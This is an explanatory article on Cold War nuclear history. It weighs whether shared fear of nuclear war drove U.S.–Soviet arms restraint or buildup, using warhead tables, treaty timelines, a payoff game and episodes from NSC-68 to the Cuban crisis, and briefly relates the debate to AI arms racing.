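# Shared fear of nuclear war as a cause of Cold War arms restraint, and whether AI resembles it

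## The nuclear rivalry from 1945 to 1991 and the terms used to explain it

The Cold War was the struggle for power and influence between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its allies, from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Nuclear weapons were central to it. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that these two states, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor, built 97 percent of the roughly 125,000 nuclear warheads produced between 1945 and 2013. Yet they also signed a long series of agreements that limited and eventually cut their forces, and historians still disagree about why. AI has revived the question because some scholars warn that calling a technology a threat to survival makes rival states race, and their critics cite the Cold War as the main counterexample.

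### The rivalry in outline

The United States exploded the first atomic device in July 1945 and dropped two bombs on Japan the next month. A Soviet test ended its monopoly in August 1949. Masters and Baumgartner write in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, a Council on Foreign Relations timeline, that most US intelligence assessments had predicted a Soviet bomb at least three years later than that. Both countries then built hydrogen bombs. The first American one, in 1952, was hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States and used a modified version to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

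In October 1962 American reconnaissance flights found secret Soviet missile bases under construction in Cuba. After a thirteen-day standoff the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles. The United States publicly pledged not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Within a year the two governments set up a hotline and signed a partial nuclear test ban. Relations eased from the late 1960s in a period known as détente, during which the two governments agreed to their first limits on missiles. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended détente.

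The early 1980s were tense. President Reagan expanded American forces, and in March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a missile shield in space. That autumn, some Soviet officials feared a surprise attack, in an episode now known as the 1983 war scare. The first widely publicised research on nuclear winter, the cooling and darkness that smoke from burning cities could cause around the globe, also appeared that autumn. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, and in Geneva that year he and Reagan declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." At Reykjavik in 1986 they came close to agreeing to abolish their offensive nuclear weapons, and in 1987 they signed their first treaty to reduce nuclear arms.

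The warhead totals run as follows.

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads (estimated) | Explosive power of the US stockpile (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 10 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 12,825 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 | 7,368 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | about 40,700 | 5,415 |
| 1991 | 19,008 | about 29,600 | 3,796 |

The American figures are official. The 1950 total and the megatonnage come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994). The later totals come from *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), a fact sheet by NNSA, the agency that maintains the warheads. The Soviet figures are estimates by Norris and Kristensen, which CNDP, an Indian disarmament group, reprints in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

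The Soviet figures above for 1986 and 1991 are lower than the published estimates of 45,000 and 35,000, which appear to include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The American totals leave such warheads out, so the 4,277 and 5,394 retired Soviet warheads estimated in Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) are subtracted here. The results are still rough. Brookings warns of great uncertainty about shorter-range Soviet weapons in particular, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) cautions that exact numbers are secret and that warheads differ substantially in destructive power.

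The United States had more warheads in 1975 than in 1962 but little more than half the explosive power. Its megatonnage peaked in 1960, and its warhead count peaked at 31,255 in 1967, five years before any treaty capped its missiles. The Soviet warhead count rose every year from 1950 to 1986 and passed the American count in 1978. Its growth showed no obvious change after the crisis of 1962 or the treaty of 1972.

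### What the two sides agreed

The dates and terms below come mainly from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, and the US government chronology *Strategic Nuclear Weapons*.

| Date | Measure | Main terms | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline agreement | Direct link between the two governments for use in a crisis | Accident prevention |
| August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water | Limit |
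| 1 July 1968 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | States without nuclear weapons forgo them; those with them promise to pursue disarmament | Limit, mostly on other states |
| 30 September 1971 | Accident Measures Agreement | Safeguards against accidental launch, and prompt notice of accidents | Accident prevention |
| May 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Rules for warships and aircraft operating close together | Accident prevention |
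| 26 May 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | At most 200, later 100, interceptors each | Limit |
| 26 May 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | Five-year cap on missile silos and submarine launch tubes | Limit |
| June 1973 | Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement | Urgent consultation if nuclear war threatens | Accident prevention |
| 18 June 1979 | SALT II | 2,250 missile launchers and bombers each; never entered into force | Limit |
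| September 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | An office in each capital for exchanging notifications | Accident prevention |
| 8 December 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Elimination of ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Reduction |
| 31 July 1991 | START I | Cut to 1,600 launchers and bombers and 6,000 deployed warheads each | Reduction |
| September–October 1991 | Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Parallel withdrawals of most short-range weapons, without a treaty | Reduction |

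Writers often call all of these restraint. The word is useful if it means a limit, reduction or safety measure that a state accepts although it could do otherwise. But the types of restraint in the last column differ greatly, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Buildup, the opposite of restraint, is growth in the number or quality of a state's nuclear forces.

Arms reductions came last. Masters and Baumgartner describe the INF Treaty as the first agreement to reduce nuclear arms rather than cap them, and by its 1991 deadline the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. But the treaties did not require either side to destroy warheads. They also mostly ignored stored and short-range weapons, as Kristensen and Norris point out, so warhead totals can change independently of treaty limits.

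An arms limit can still allow an arsenal to grow. SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, let the Soviet Union go from 740 submarine launch tubes to 950 and the United States from 656 to 710, provided that each retired older launchers. It did not cap warheads, and the estimated Soviet total rose from 14,478 in 1972 to 23,044 in 1977, over the agreement's five-year term. The test ban likewise allowed both sides to keep testing underground.

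A government can badly want to prevent accidental war and still build missiles as fast as it can, because measures against accidents need not limit weapons. *Arms Control Agreements*, a list by the Federation of American Scientists, puts these measures under a separate heading, "risk reduction." Most are confidence-building measures, such as notifications or communication links, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. The 1971 agreement required each side to tell the other at once if unidentified objects appeared on its early-warning systems, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Geneva Summit. Key nuclear arms control treaties signed by US and USSR*.

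### The concepts behind the arguments

A security dilemma exists when what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe and provokes a response, even if neither wants war. The Pershing II missiles that NATO began to deploy in West Germany in 1983 are a standard example. NATO governments saw them as an answer to new Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe, but Soviet leaders saw them as weapons that could strike targets in Russia with very little warning, and had reason to respond.

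Mutual vulnerability means that neither side can escape devastating retaliation, whoever strikes first. It depends on each side having some weapons that would survive an attack, such as those on submarines at sea, and on the other side having no defence good enough to stop them. The ABM Treaty protected the second condition by keeping missile defences small. TASS, the Russian state news agency, describes the result as "equal vulnerability", meaning that neither side could strike first without fear of retaliation. The idea is uncomfortable because a government must deliberately leave its own population exposed. SDI alarmed Moscow partly because a working shield would have left only the Soviet Union exposed.

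Parity means rough equality in strategic nuclear forces, those with the range to hit the other side's homeland. SALT II expressed it as a limit of 2,250 launchers and bombers for each side. Parity differs from mutual vulnerability, because a state with far fewer weapons than its enemy may still have enough to destroy it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that much of the American advantage had disappeared from the early 1960s. That date is too early if they mean the number of weapons, because the United States had nearly eight warheads for every Soviet one in 1962. It is more plausible if they mean vulnerability.

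Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union verified SALT I and the ABM Treaty mainly with satellites and other remote sensing. The INF Treaty added inspectors on the ground, who had to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it did not ban and which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe the solution, a detector that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

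Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures become acceptable. In the theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, someone with authority declares that a valued thing may not survive, and the normal rules can be set aside only if an audience accepts this. Reagan's SDI speech fits this pattern because it presented Soviet missiles as a danger that called for a shield in space, which critics said would break the ABM Treaty. The valued thing is usually a nation, but it can be larger. When Reagan and Gorbachev said in Geneva that nobody could win a nuclear war, they named the war itself as the danger.

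### The backfire claim

The backfire claim is that presenting a danger as a security threat makes rivals race and so increases the danger. Its proponents argue that once leaders believe national survival depends on a technology, they care more about getting ahead than about being careful, and come to fear the rival more than the technology. In this account, decisions then move into the security establishment, where scientists who doubt the technology's safety lose influence and proposals for a pause start to sound like accepting defeat. Proponents add that a country can start racing even when its rival is not, and cite the American alarm in the late 1950s over a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist.

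Today they apply the warning mainly to AI. One of their targets is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which treats the development of superintelligent AI as a contest that the United States must win against China.

Read broadly, the claim is that any talk of existential threat backfires. The political scientist Nathan Sears defends a narrower version, in which the harm comes when leaders put the nation's survival ahead of humanity's. The two versions differ in what people fear. Fear of the rival is fear of what the other state will do or gain. In shared threat perception, each rival sees the same event, here nuclear war itself, as a grave danger and knows that the other does too. If shared threat perception produced the agreements of 1963 to 1991, the broad version is wrong, but the narrow one may still hold.

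The argument relies heavily on the Cold War case because no other pair of enemies has bargained for so long over weapons that could destroy them both. Fujimoto and Benz choose it as their model for controlling military AI for a similar reason, since it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building arrangements that each could check. The ozone treaties are a poorer test because no government expected refrigerants to help it defeat a rival.

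### Telling cause from sequence

The hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban crisis, and the INF Treaty came four years after the 1983 scare. This timing is weak evidence that the scares led to the agreements, because the table lists thirteen agreements in 28 years, so a scare in almost any year would soon have been followed by one. Fujimoto and Benz write that the instability of the arms race "initiated the era of arms control." That may well be true, but they give only the order of events and don't test whether one caused the other.

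Several of the agreements were also under way before the scares that supposedly caused them. Masters and Baumgartner record that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused nuclear testing after 1958 while they discussed a permanent ban, four years before the Cuban missile crisis. In November 1981 Reagan proposed removing all intermediate-range missiles, and in June 1982 he proposed deep cuts in strategic arms, both before the scares of autumn 1983. Other things also changed in the same years, including the Soviet leadership.

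Three explanations therefore compete. Shared fear of nuclear war may have restrained the superpowers; fear may mostly have armed them; or restraint may have had other causes, such as cost, parity or pressure at home. Some kinds of evidence can help to decide between them in a particular case:

- Private records from the time, such as diaries, letters and minutes of meetings. They are worth more than speeches, which leaders also use to win over voters or embarrass a rival, and usually more than memoirs.
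- A position that changed after the event. Gorbachev insisted at Reykjavik on tying other cuts to limits on SDI, then dropped that condition for the INF Treaty. The change is clear enough, but it came after a failed summit, and more than three years after the war scare.
- Proposals that predate the event. These count against the view that a scare supplied the idea. They leave open whether it made a government accept terms that it had been refusing.
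- A fit between the fear and the measure. Leaders who had waited hours for each other's messages in a crisis had an obvious reason to want a hotline. Their reason to stop testing in the atmosphere is less obvious, and public worry about radioactive fallout may explain it better.
- Evidence from both capitals. Fright in Washington alone is not shared threat perception.
- Cases that do not fit. The SALT talks opened in November 1969, seven years after Cuba and with no comparable superpower crisis just before them. Scares that led to no agreement matter for the same reason.

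Timing is a further difficulty. Some scholars argue that the important effect of a crisis is nuclear learning, a lasting change in leaders' beliefs about nuclear weapons caused by experience or new knowledge. Such learning could take years to lead to a treaty, so a long delay between crisis and treaty does not rule it out as a cause. But a longer delay also gives other causes more time to act, so the argument has to rely more on what leaders wrote and said in private.

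## The case that shared fear of nuclear war produced restraint

The argument that shared fear restrained the superpowers starts from the fact that a nuclear war would have ruined both. Even governments that disagree about everything else share an interest in avoiding that, and they can bargain over it if both see it clearly. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence director at the US Department of Energy, makes a short version of the argument in comments on the Cuban crisis that Fulham collected for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation. He writes that both sides, shaken by the near miss, "set about in grim determination to constrain the nuclear arms race," and he lists a decade of agreements that followed. The list alone does little to show that fear caused the agreements, and a stronger case would need to explain how fear changes what governments do.

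### How governments learn

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye objected to explaining relations between the superpowers by Realism alone. Realists hold that states compete for power and security because no higher authority protects them. Nye thought this was partly right, but added that governments can also learn. In his *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011), learning slowly changes what a government considers its national interest, as well as its beliefs and policies. A government that concludes it cannot win a nuclear war has learned in this sense because its goals have changed, whereas working out how to build more accurate missiles only gives it a better way to pursue the goals it already had.

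Nye looked for learning in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the kinds of forces that deterrence requires. The amount of learning varied by area, and in some areas he also found a regime, meaning a set of rules and expectations that states follow on a particular issue. No regime governed the rivalry as a whole, so the two governments could, for example, cooperate on preventing accidents while competing hard everywhere else.

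His later account puts the areas in a rough order. Awareness of how destructive the weapons were led to some basic rules of prudence: no direct fighting between the two countries, no use of nuclear weapons, and communication during a crisis. Cooperation against the spread of the bomb began in the mid-1960s, and agreements about the arms race itself came in the 1970s. That order fits the fear explanation, because the rules most closely tied to nuclear war came first. It would also fit if governments made the easier promises first and the harder ones last.

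For much of this time the two sides learned separately. Winston Churchill predicted in 1955, after the hydrogen bomb arrived, that "safety will be the sturdy child of terror." Nikita Khrushchev recalled that when he first learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for days until he became convinced his country could never use them. Nye treats these as parallel lessons that led to similar beliefs long before cooperation. He puts the delay at more than two decades, which fits the arms limits of 1972 but is too long for the hotline and test ban of 1963.

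Khrushchev's recollection ends with "But all the same we must be prepared." A leader can believe that nobody will ever use these weapons and still want more of them. So Nye's evidence is better on why the superpowers avoided nuclear war than on why they limited their arsenals. Even for the avoidance of war, Nye's 1987 notes quote a rival explanation from the historian John Lewis Gaddis, that American caution may have owed more to moral scruple and public relations than to fear of escalation.

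The people in a government also do not all learn the same lesson at once. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers, told a government adviser that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack he would destroy them on the ground. When the adviser protested that this was not national policy, LeMay replied, "It's my policy." Soviet officers disagreed with one another too. The notes to Nye's 1987 article quote General Talenskii, who in 1965 called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could still serve political ends, and Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin, who warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament." Such divisions are compatible with the fear explanation, since very few people in either country decided whether to sign a treaty, but its proponents do have to show that those few had learned the lesson.

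### Fear as the teacher

In *The shattered crystal ball* (1990), the psychologist James Blight studies what the Cuban crisis was like for the men who had to manage it, and gives emotion a larger role. He argues that in October 1962 fear taught leaders caution, contrary to the common assumption that it clouds judgement. They most feared that events were slipping out of their control and that a war neither side wanted might start anyway. Once they felt this, pressing an advantage looked more dangerous to them than giving something up.

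This would explain why a crisis could change minds when years of information had not. Both governments had tested hydrogen bombs well before 1962 and knew roughly what one would do to a city. They had much less experience of being days or hours from having to use them.

Two people with unusual knowledge of the crisis endorsed Blight's account. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary at the time, wrote that he remembered "well the fear of which he writes so persuasively." Sergei Khrushchev, the Soviet leader's son, thought the book was also true of the leadership in Moscow. Both endorsements were printed to promote the book. They are better evidence of fear in Washington than in Moscow, because McNamara took part in the American decisions, while Sergei Khrushchev was not one of the Soviet leaders.

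Blight's argument doesn't by itself show that fear produced arms restraint. Caution can end a crisis, but it doesn't limit anyone's weapons a year later unless the fear lasts or has some lasting effect. Mowatt-Larssen believes that the fear of 1962 has since given way to complacency. If restraint depended on the feeling itself, it should have weakened as memories faded and new leaders took over, whereas restraint based on Nye's kind of learning could outlast the people who had been afraid, particularly once they had written the lesson into a treaty.

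### Agreement among the great powers

In his 2022 dissertation, Nathan Sears asked more broadly why states so often fail to act against dangers to all of humanity. He used the term macrosecuritization for securitization on behalf of something larger than a nation, in this case humanity. By his definition, macrosecuritization fails when someone with a fair claim to authority warns of such a danger and offers a way out, but states still do too little to reduce the danger.

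Sears finds that consensus among the great powers decides the outcome. No world government can act on humanity's behalf, so the strongest states must agree that the danger is real and that it matters more than their rivalry. When they don't, their fear of one another outweighs their fear of the common danger. He names three things that affect whether they agree: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have the influence and the motive to promote their own account of the threat, and what leaders believe. Only the last is about fear, so a stable balance of power might make consensus possible even if leaders were no more frightened than before.

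He examined ten cases and counted four as full or partial successes: the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter. The other six were the international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI.

Other scholars would score the cases differently. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his colleague, questions whether the ban on biological weapons was a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then launched the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also thinks Sears missed a good example of consensus in the limits on missile defences. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has ever succeeded. The disagreement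 is partly about what success means. Of the four cases that concern nuclear weapons, Sears counts international control and prohibition as failures and the other two as at least partial successes. Only the two failures would have required the superpowers to give up national arsenals. By a strict standard all four failed, because nuclear weapons still exist.

The argument may also be circular. If a scholar takes the great powers' action against a danger as evidence that they agreed on it, then the finding that agreement leads to action is true by definition. To avoid this, the scholar needs evidence of each government's beliefs other than the treaty it signed.

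For the bomb's first years, such evidence points to disagreement. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) extends Sears's argument to that period. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, explains that leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, but President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the weapons and found them hard to give up. On this account, shared fear came too late to prevent nuclear arsenals and could at most limit them.

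### From fear to agreement

Taken together, these accounts suggest a chain of four steps. Each is necessary, and the chain can break at any of them.

1. Something makes nuclear war feel close. People can believe in a danger for years without acting on it. Cold War surveys found that many Americans thought a nuclear war might well kill them, yet most did not name it among the country's biggest problems. They thought of it as a matter for the distant future and one they could do nothing about. A crisis, or new scientific knowledge, can change that for the people in charge.
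2. Leaders locate the danger in the war itself. The same frightening week can teach that nuclear war is intolerable or that the enemy is. The first lesson gives a leader a reason to bargain, while the second gives him a reason to arm.
3. Each side learns that the other has drawn the same conclusion. A frightened government that believes its rival is unafraid has to expect the rival to exploit any concession. Private letters, a leader's visible caution or a small unilateral step can supply the missing knowledge.
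4. The two sides make an agreement small enough to be safe. They still distrust each other, so they begin with measures that would cost little if the other side cheated.

Even a government that cares only about its own country has reason enough to avoid a war that would destroy it. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, points out that national security and the survival of humanity often overlap, since a policy that ends in catastrophe fails to protect the nation too.

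### A worked example

A simple game makes the reasoning exact. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Two states each choose whether to build more weapons or restrain themselves. If only one builds, it gains 10 in power and the other loses 10. Building subtracts 2 from a state's payoff. The chance of disaster is 0 if both restrain themselves, 0.10 if one builds and 0.15 if both build. Disaster subtracts L from each state's payoff, no matter who built.

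A lone builder therefore expects 10 − 2 − 0.10L, and a lone restrainer expects −10 − 0.10L. If both build, each expects −2 − 0.15L. If both restrain, each gets 0. The table shows one player's results at three values of L.

| L | Both restrain | Builds alone | Restrains alone | Both build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6 | −12 | −5 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 120 | 0 | −4 | −22 | −20 | Do what the rival does |
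| 200 | 0 | −12 | −30 | −32 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

At L = 20 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by building, so both build and end with −5, although both would have had 0 if neither had built.

At L = 120 the better choice depends on what the rival does. Restraint is better than building by 4 if the rival restrains and worse by 2 if the rival builds. If p is the chance that the rival will restrain, restraint is the better bet when 4p is greater than 2(1 − p), or when p is above one third. Between L = 80 and L = 160 the threshold for p is 160/L − 1, which falls from 60 percent at L = 100 to about 7 percent at L = 150. Above L = 160, as in the last row, a state restrains even if it is sure that its rival will build.

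So far this supports the fear explanation, since more fear of disaster leads to more restraint, but the fear has to be shared. Suppose one government sees L = 120 and the other sees L = 20. The second will build whatever the first does. The first knows this and also builds, because building gives it −20 and restraint gives it −22. Both also build if each sees L = 120 but wrongly believes the other sees 20. If the more frightened side instead sees L = 200 while the other still sees 20, it restrains itself alone and its rival takes the advantage.

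Fear of the rival has the opposite effect. If L stays at 120 for both sides but the lone restrainer's loss from falling behind rises from 10 to 30, restraint still gains 4 if the rival restrains but now loses 22 if the rival builds. A side must then be about 85 percent confident (22/26) that its rival will restrain, up from one third. L would have to rise to 320 to bring the required confidence back down to one third. In this game, a scare that makes leaders much more afraid of war can still leave them less willing to restrain themselves if it also makes them more afraid of falling behind.

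The same arithmetic shows why limited agreements help. If a treaty covers only a minor weapon, or if inspectors would catch cheating early, a state loses less when it shows restraint and its rival does not. At L = 120, cutting that loss from 10 to 7 is enough to make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. An agreement can therefore result from better terms or better satellites, without any increase in fear, as well as from fear itself.

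L measures only how bad a disaster would be. Leaders may also change their minds about how likely one is. This has the same effect in the game, which multiplies likelihood by L, so doubling both chances of disaster is equivalent to doubling L. Blight's frightened leaders were learning about likelihood, because they had found out how easily events could escape their control. Research on nuclear winter was mainly about the severity of a disaster, which is L.

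A single round also leaves out the future. Nye notes that rivals who expect to meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate without any crisis, because each knows that cheating will bring retaliation. If both states restrain until one builds, and both build in every round after that, then even at L = 20 restraint is in the interest of any state that values the next round at least 55 percent as much as the present one. Patience can therefore explain some of the restraint that the fear explanation attributes to fear.

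### What the view must show

To explain any particular agreement, the fear explanation needs evidence that a scare strengthened the shared perception of threat and that leaders in both capitals believed more weapons would make nuclear war more likely. The game assumes the second point, but a leader who thinks that weakness invites attack will treat a higher L as a reason to build more weapons.

The fear must then have changed what the two governments were willing to sign. If they would have accepted the same terms without the scare, because the terms now required them to give up little or were easy to check, then fear had little effect. The scare must also not have increased their fear of falling behind so much that it cancelled out the push toward restraint.

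If shared fear of nuclear war produced restraint, scares felt by only one side should rarely have led to agreements, and measures to prevent accidents should have come sooner after scares than weapons cuts did. The explanation could still be right if restraint had other causes too and the buildup continued.

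## The case that nuclear fear drove buildup

On the opposing view, governments mostly responded to the same fear by building weapons. A leader who dreads a nuclear attack wants to make one less likely, and can buy another hundred missiles without the rival's consent, which a treaty would require. Fear is also useful to people who wanted the missiles anyway. A general or a presidential candidate can win an argument about budgets by describing a danger that hardly anyone without access to secret intelligence can check.

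Five episodes make up most of the case. Four are American and one is Soviet, partly because historians know much more about decisions in Washington than in Moscow.

### The Soviet bomb, the hydrogen bomb and NSC-68

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, American officials argued in secret over whether to respond with a hydrogen bomb. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, opponents thought the United States had to forgo the weapon before it could persuade anyone else to. Advocates replied that the Soviet Union would build one sooner or later, so forgoing it would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. In terms of the two-state game, the advocates put the chance of Soviet restraint near zero. Two opponents, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, feared the weapon whoever owned it, calling it "a danger to humanity as a whole"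 because its power had no upper limit.

Paul Nitze, who directed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff at the time, recalled in a 1993 lecture that the argument over the hydrogen bomb came down to whether the Soviet Union could build one (reprinted in Nitze and Drew, *NSC-68*, 1994). In January 1950 Truman heard that it could, and he ordered faster work on the bomb. Nitze added that the Soviet programme had begun three months earlier. If he was right, American restraint would have come too late to prevent that programme from starting, though nobody found out whether an agreement could have stopped it. Truman's public announcement promised that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950, Truman Library).

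Truman also ordered a review of American strategy. Nitze led the drafting of the resulting report, NSC-68, which reached the president in April 1950. Intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. The drafters reckoned that 100 bombs delivered on American targets would seriously damage the country, and they feared that Moscow might be tempted to strike first once it could deliver that many. The estimate for 1950 was at least double the five warheads that Norris and Kristensen now attribute to the Soviet Union. The agencies also credited the Soviet army with 175 combat-ready divisions, but only a third were at full strength.

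Few documents fit the idea of securitization as closely as NSC-68. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote that it was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into a decision. Nitze disputed that in 1993, but in March 1950 he had told colleagues that they needed "a gospel which lends itself to preaching." He also left the cost out of the paper. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, quotes his 1953 admission that he had about $50 billion a year in mind and that other officials would never have endorsed the paper with that figure in it.

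In early 1950, Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs, and other consultants raised versions of the security dilemma with Nitze, objecting that a buildup would alarm Moscow. Nitze was unmoved because he believed that American weakness had provoked the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor and would similarly encourage Soviet risk-taking. The drafters also considered early negotiations but decided that talks would be fruitless until the United States was stronger.

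The Korean War is the obvious rival explanation for the buildup. Truman had spoken in 1948 of cutting the defence budget to between $5 billion and $7 billion, and his defence secretary, Louis Johnson, had promised to hold it at about $13 billion. In April 1950 Truman sent NSC-68 back with a request for cost estimates, and he still had not approved it when North Korea invaded the South in June. He accepted its conclusions on 30 September and eventually accepted a budget of $48.2 billion. The alarm of 1949 had therefore not been enough to increase the budget, and might never have been without the war. Still, a war in Korea did not have to lead to rearmament in Europe. The invasion persuaded Truman to spend more, and NSC-68 gave him a plan that extended well beyond Korea.

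Most of the new money went to conventional forces, which weakens the episode as evidence about nuclear weapons. The drafters expected the value of American nuclear forces to decline toward zero as Soviet forces caught up, though they wanted more bombs, and more powerful ones, in the meantime. The American stockpile grew tenfold, from 170 warheads in 1949 to 1,703 in 1954, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (1993). But it had already more than tripled during 1949, and a Soviet test at the end of August can hardly explain that.

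### Sputnik and the missile gap

The predicted year of greatest danger kept changing. In NSC-68, it was 1954. *America's Cold Warrior* recounts that Nitze, by then out of government, wrote a memo that year warning that 1958 and 1960 would be especially dangerous. After the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, a committee advising President Eisenhower chose 1959.

The *Gaither Report* (1957) warned that Soviet intercontinental missiles might soon be able to attack the bases of the Strategic Air Command, America's nuclear bomber force, while it was "almost completely vulnerable." It called the next two years critical and the risk of delay "unacceptable," and recommended a reliable warning system and bombers that could take off within 7 to 22 minutes. These measures make a force harder to destroy on the ground, which can steady a crisis, but they also leave people very little time to discover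 that a warning is false.

Politicians turned the fear into claims of a "missile gap," which John F. Kennedy used against Richard Nixon in the 1960 election. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* contrasts those claims with the 1961 intelligence estimate, which the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg described in his memoir. The Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Army and Navy analysts had doubted the gap, but their dissents had little influence.

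Of the five episodes, this one supports the backfire claim most clearly, because the United States was racing against a rival that had barely started. The *Bulletin* article describes it as "suboptimal arming," the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a buildup that poorly fits the dangers a state actually faces.

It is harder to say how much of the buildup the scare caused, because the factories were already expanding. The American stockpile rose from 5,543 warheads in 1957 to 25,540 in 1962, an average of about 4,000 a year, compared with about 1,850 in the year before Sputnik. But the growth rate fell from about 50 percent a year just before Sputnik to about 36 percent a year after it.

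Some strategists thought at the time that the scare had achieved too little. Albert Wohlstetter complained in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Foreign Affairs, January 1959) that the first shock of Sputnik had almost worn off and had left only a slight increase in planned bomber and missile production. He wanted a larger effort, which gave him a motive to play down what the government had done. By contrast, a congressional letter in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) ranks the Gaither Report with NSC-68 among the most influential documents in modern American strategy. Both judgements can be right, because a report can change how officials think about war long before it changes what they buy.

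If fear of a Soviet lead was driving the programme, the discovery in 1961 that no such lead existed should have slowed it, but the warhead count kept climbing until 1967. Sceptics infer that factories, rivalry among the armed services and earlier commitments mattered more than estimates of the threat. Proponents can answer that fear started programmes that were then hard to stop. That is a reasonable account of how a mistaken alarm can do lasting damage, but if it is right, something other than the original fear was keeping the buildup going by the mid-1960s.

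### The Soviet buildup after Cuba

If Blight is right, the men who managed the Cuban crisis learned caution from it. Some officials in Moscow also learned that weakness was humiliating. Khrushchev had given up trying to match American air power and relied instead on intercontinental missiles, which proved slow and expensive to develop. By 1962, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Cuban missile crisis*, the Soviet military knew it was far behind. Shorter-range missiles in Cuba would have narrowed the gap quickly, but Khrushchev had to withdraw them publicly, while the American concession on Turkey stayed secret.

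Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, worked out the details of the settlement with the American negotiator John McCloy. Histories of the crisis often repeat, in varying words, his supposed remark to McCloy that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalls in his memoir, excerpted in Time as *Breaking with Moscow*, that the usually calm Kuznetsov declared among colleagues that the country would "never tolerate such humiliation" again.

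Shevchenko goes further, writing that military arguments won in Moscow as a result of the crisis. He writes that whenever anyone objected to building more and better strategic weapons, someone would reply, "Remember Cuba?" He was writing years later for Western readers, so his dialogue warrants some caution, but it is still useful evidence of how an official could use the memory of the crisis to silence a colleague.

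The estimated Soviet stockpile more than quadrupled in the decade after the crisis. But it was already growing, and the Soviet Union had spent years developing intercontinental missiles before it sent any missiles to Cuba. A government so far behind its rival had reason to keep building even without the crisis. Leonid Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev in October 1964, and the new leaders may have had their own reasons to favour the military. The crisis probably did more to weaken opposition to the buildup than to start it.

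Kuznetsov, as Shevchenko quotes him, expressed a fear of being helpless the next time, not a fear of nuclear war. That fear could coexist with a real wish to avoid war, as the agreements of 1963 suggest.

### Team B and the window of vulnerability

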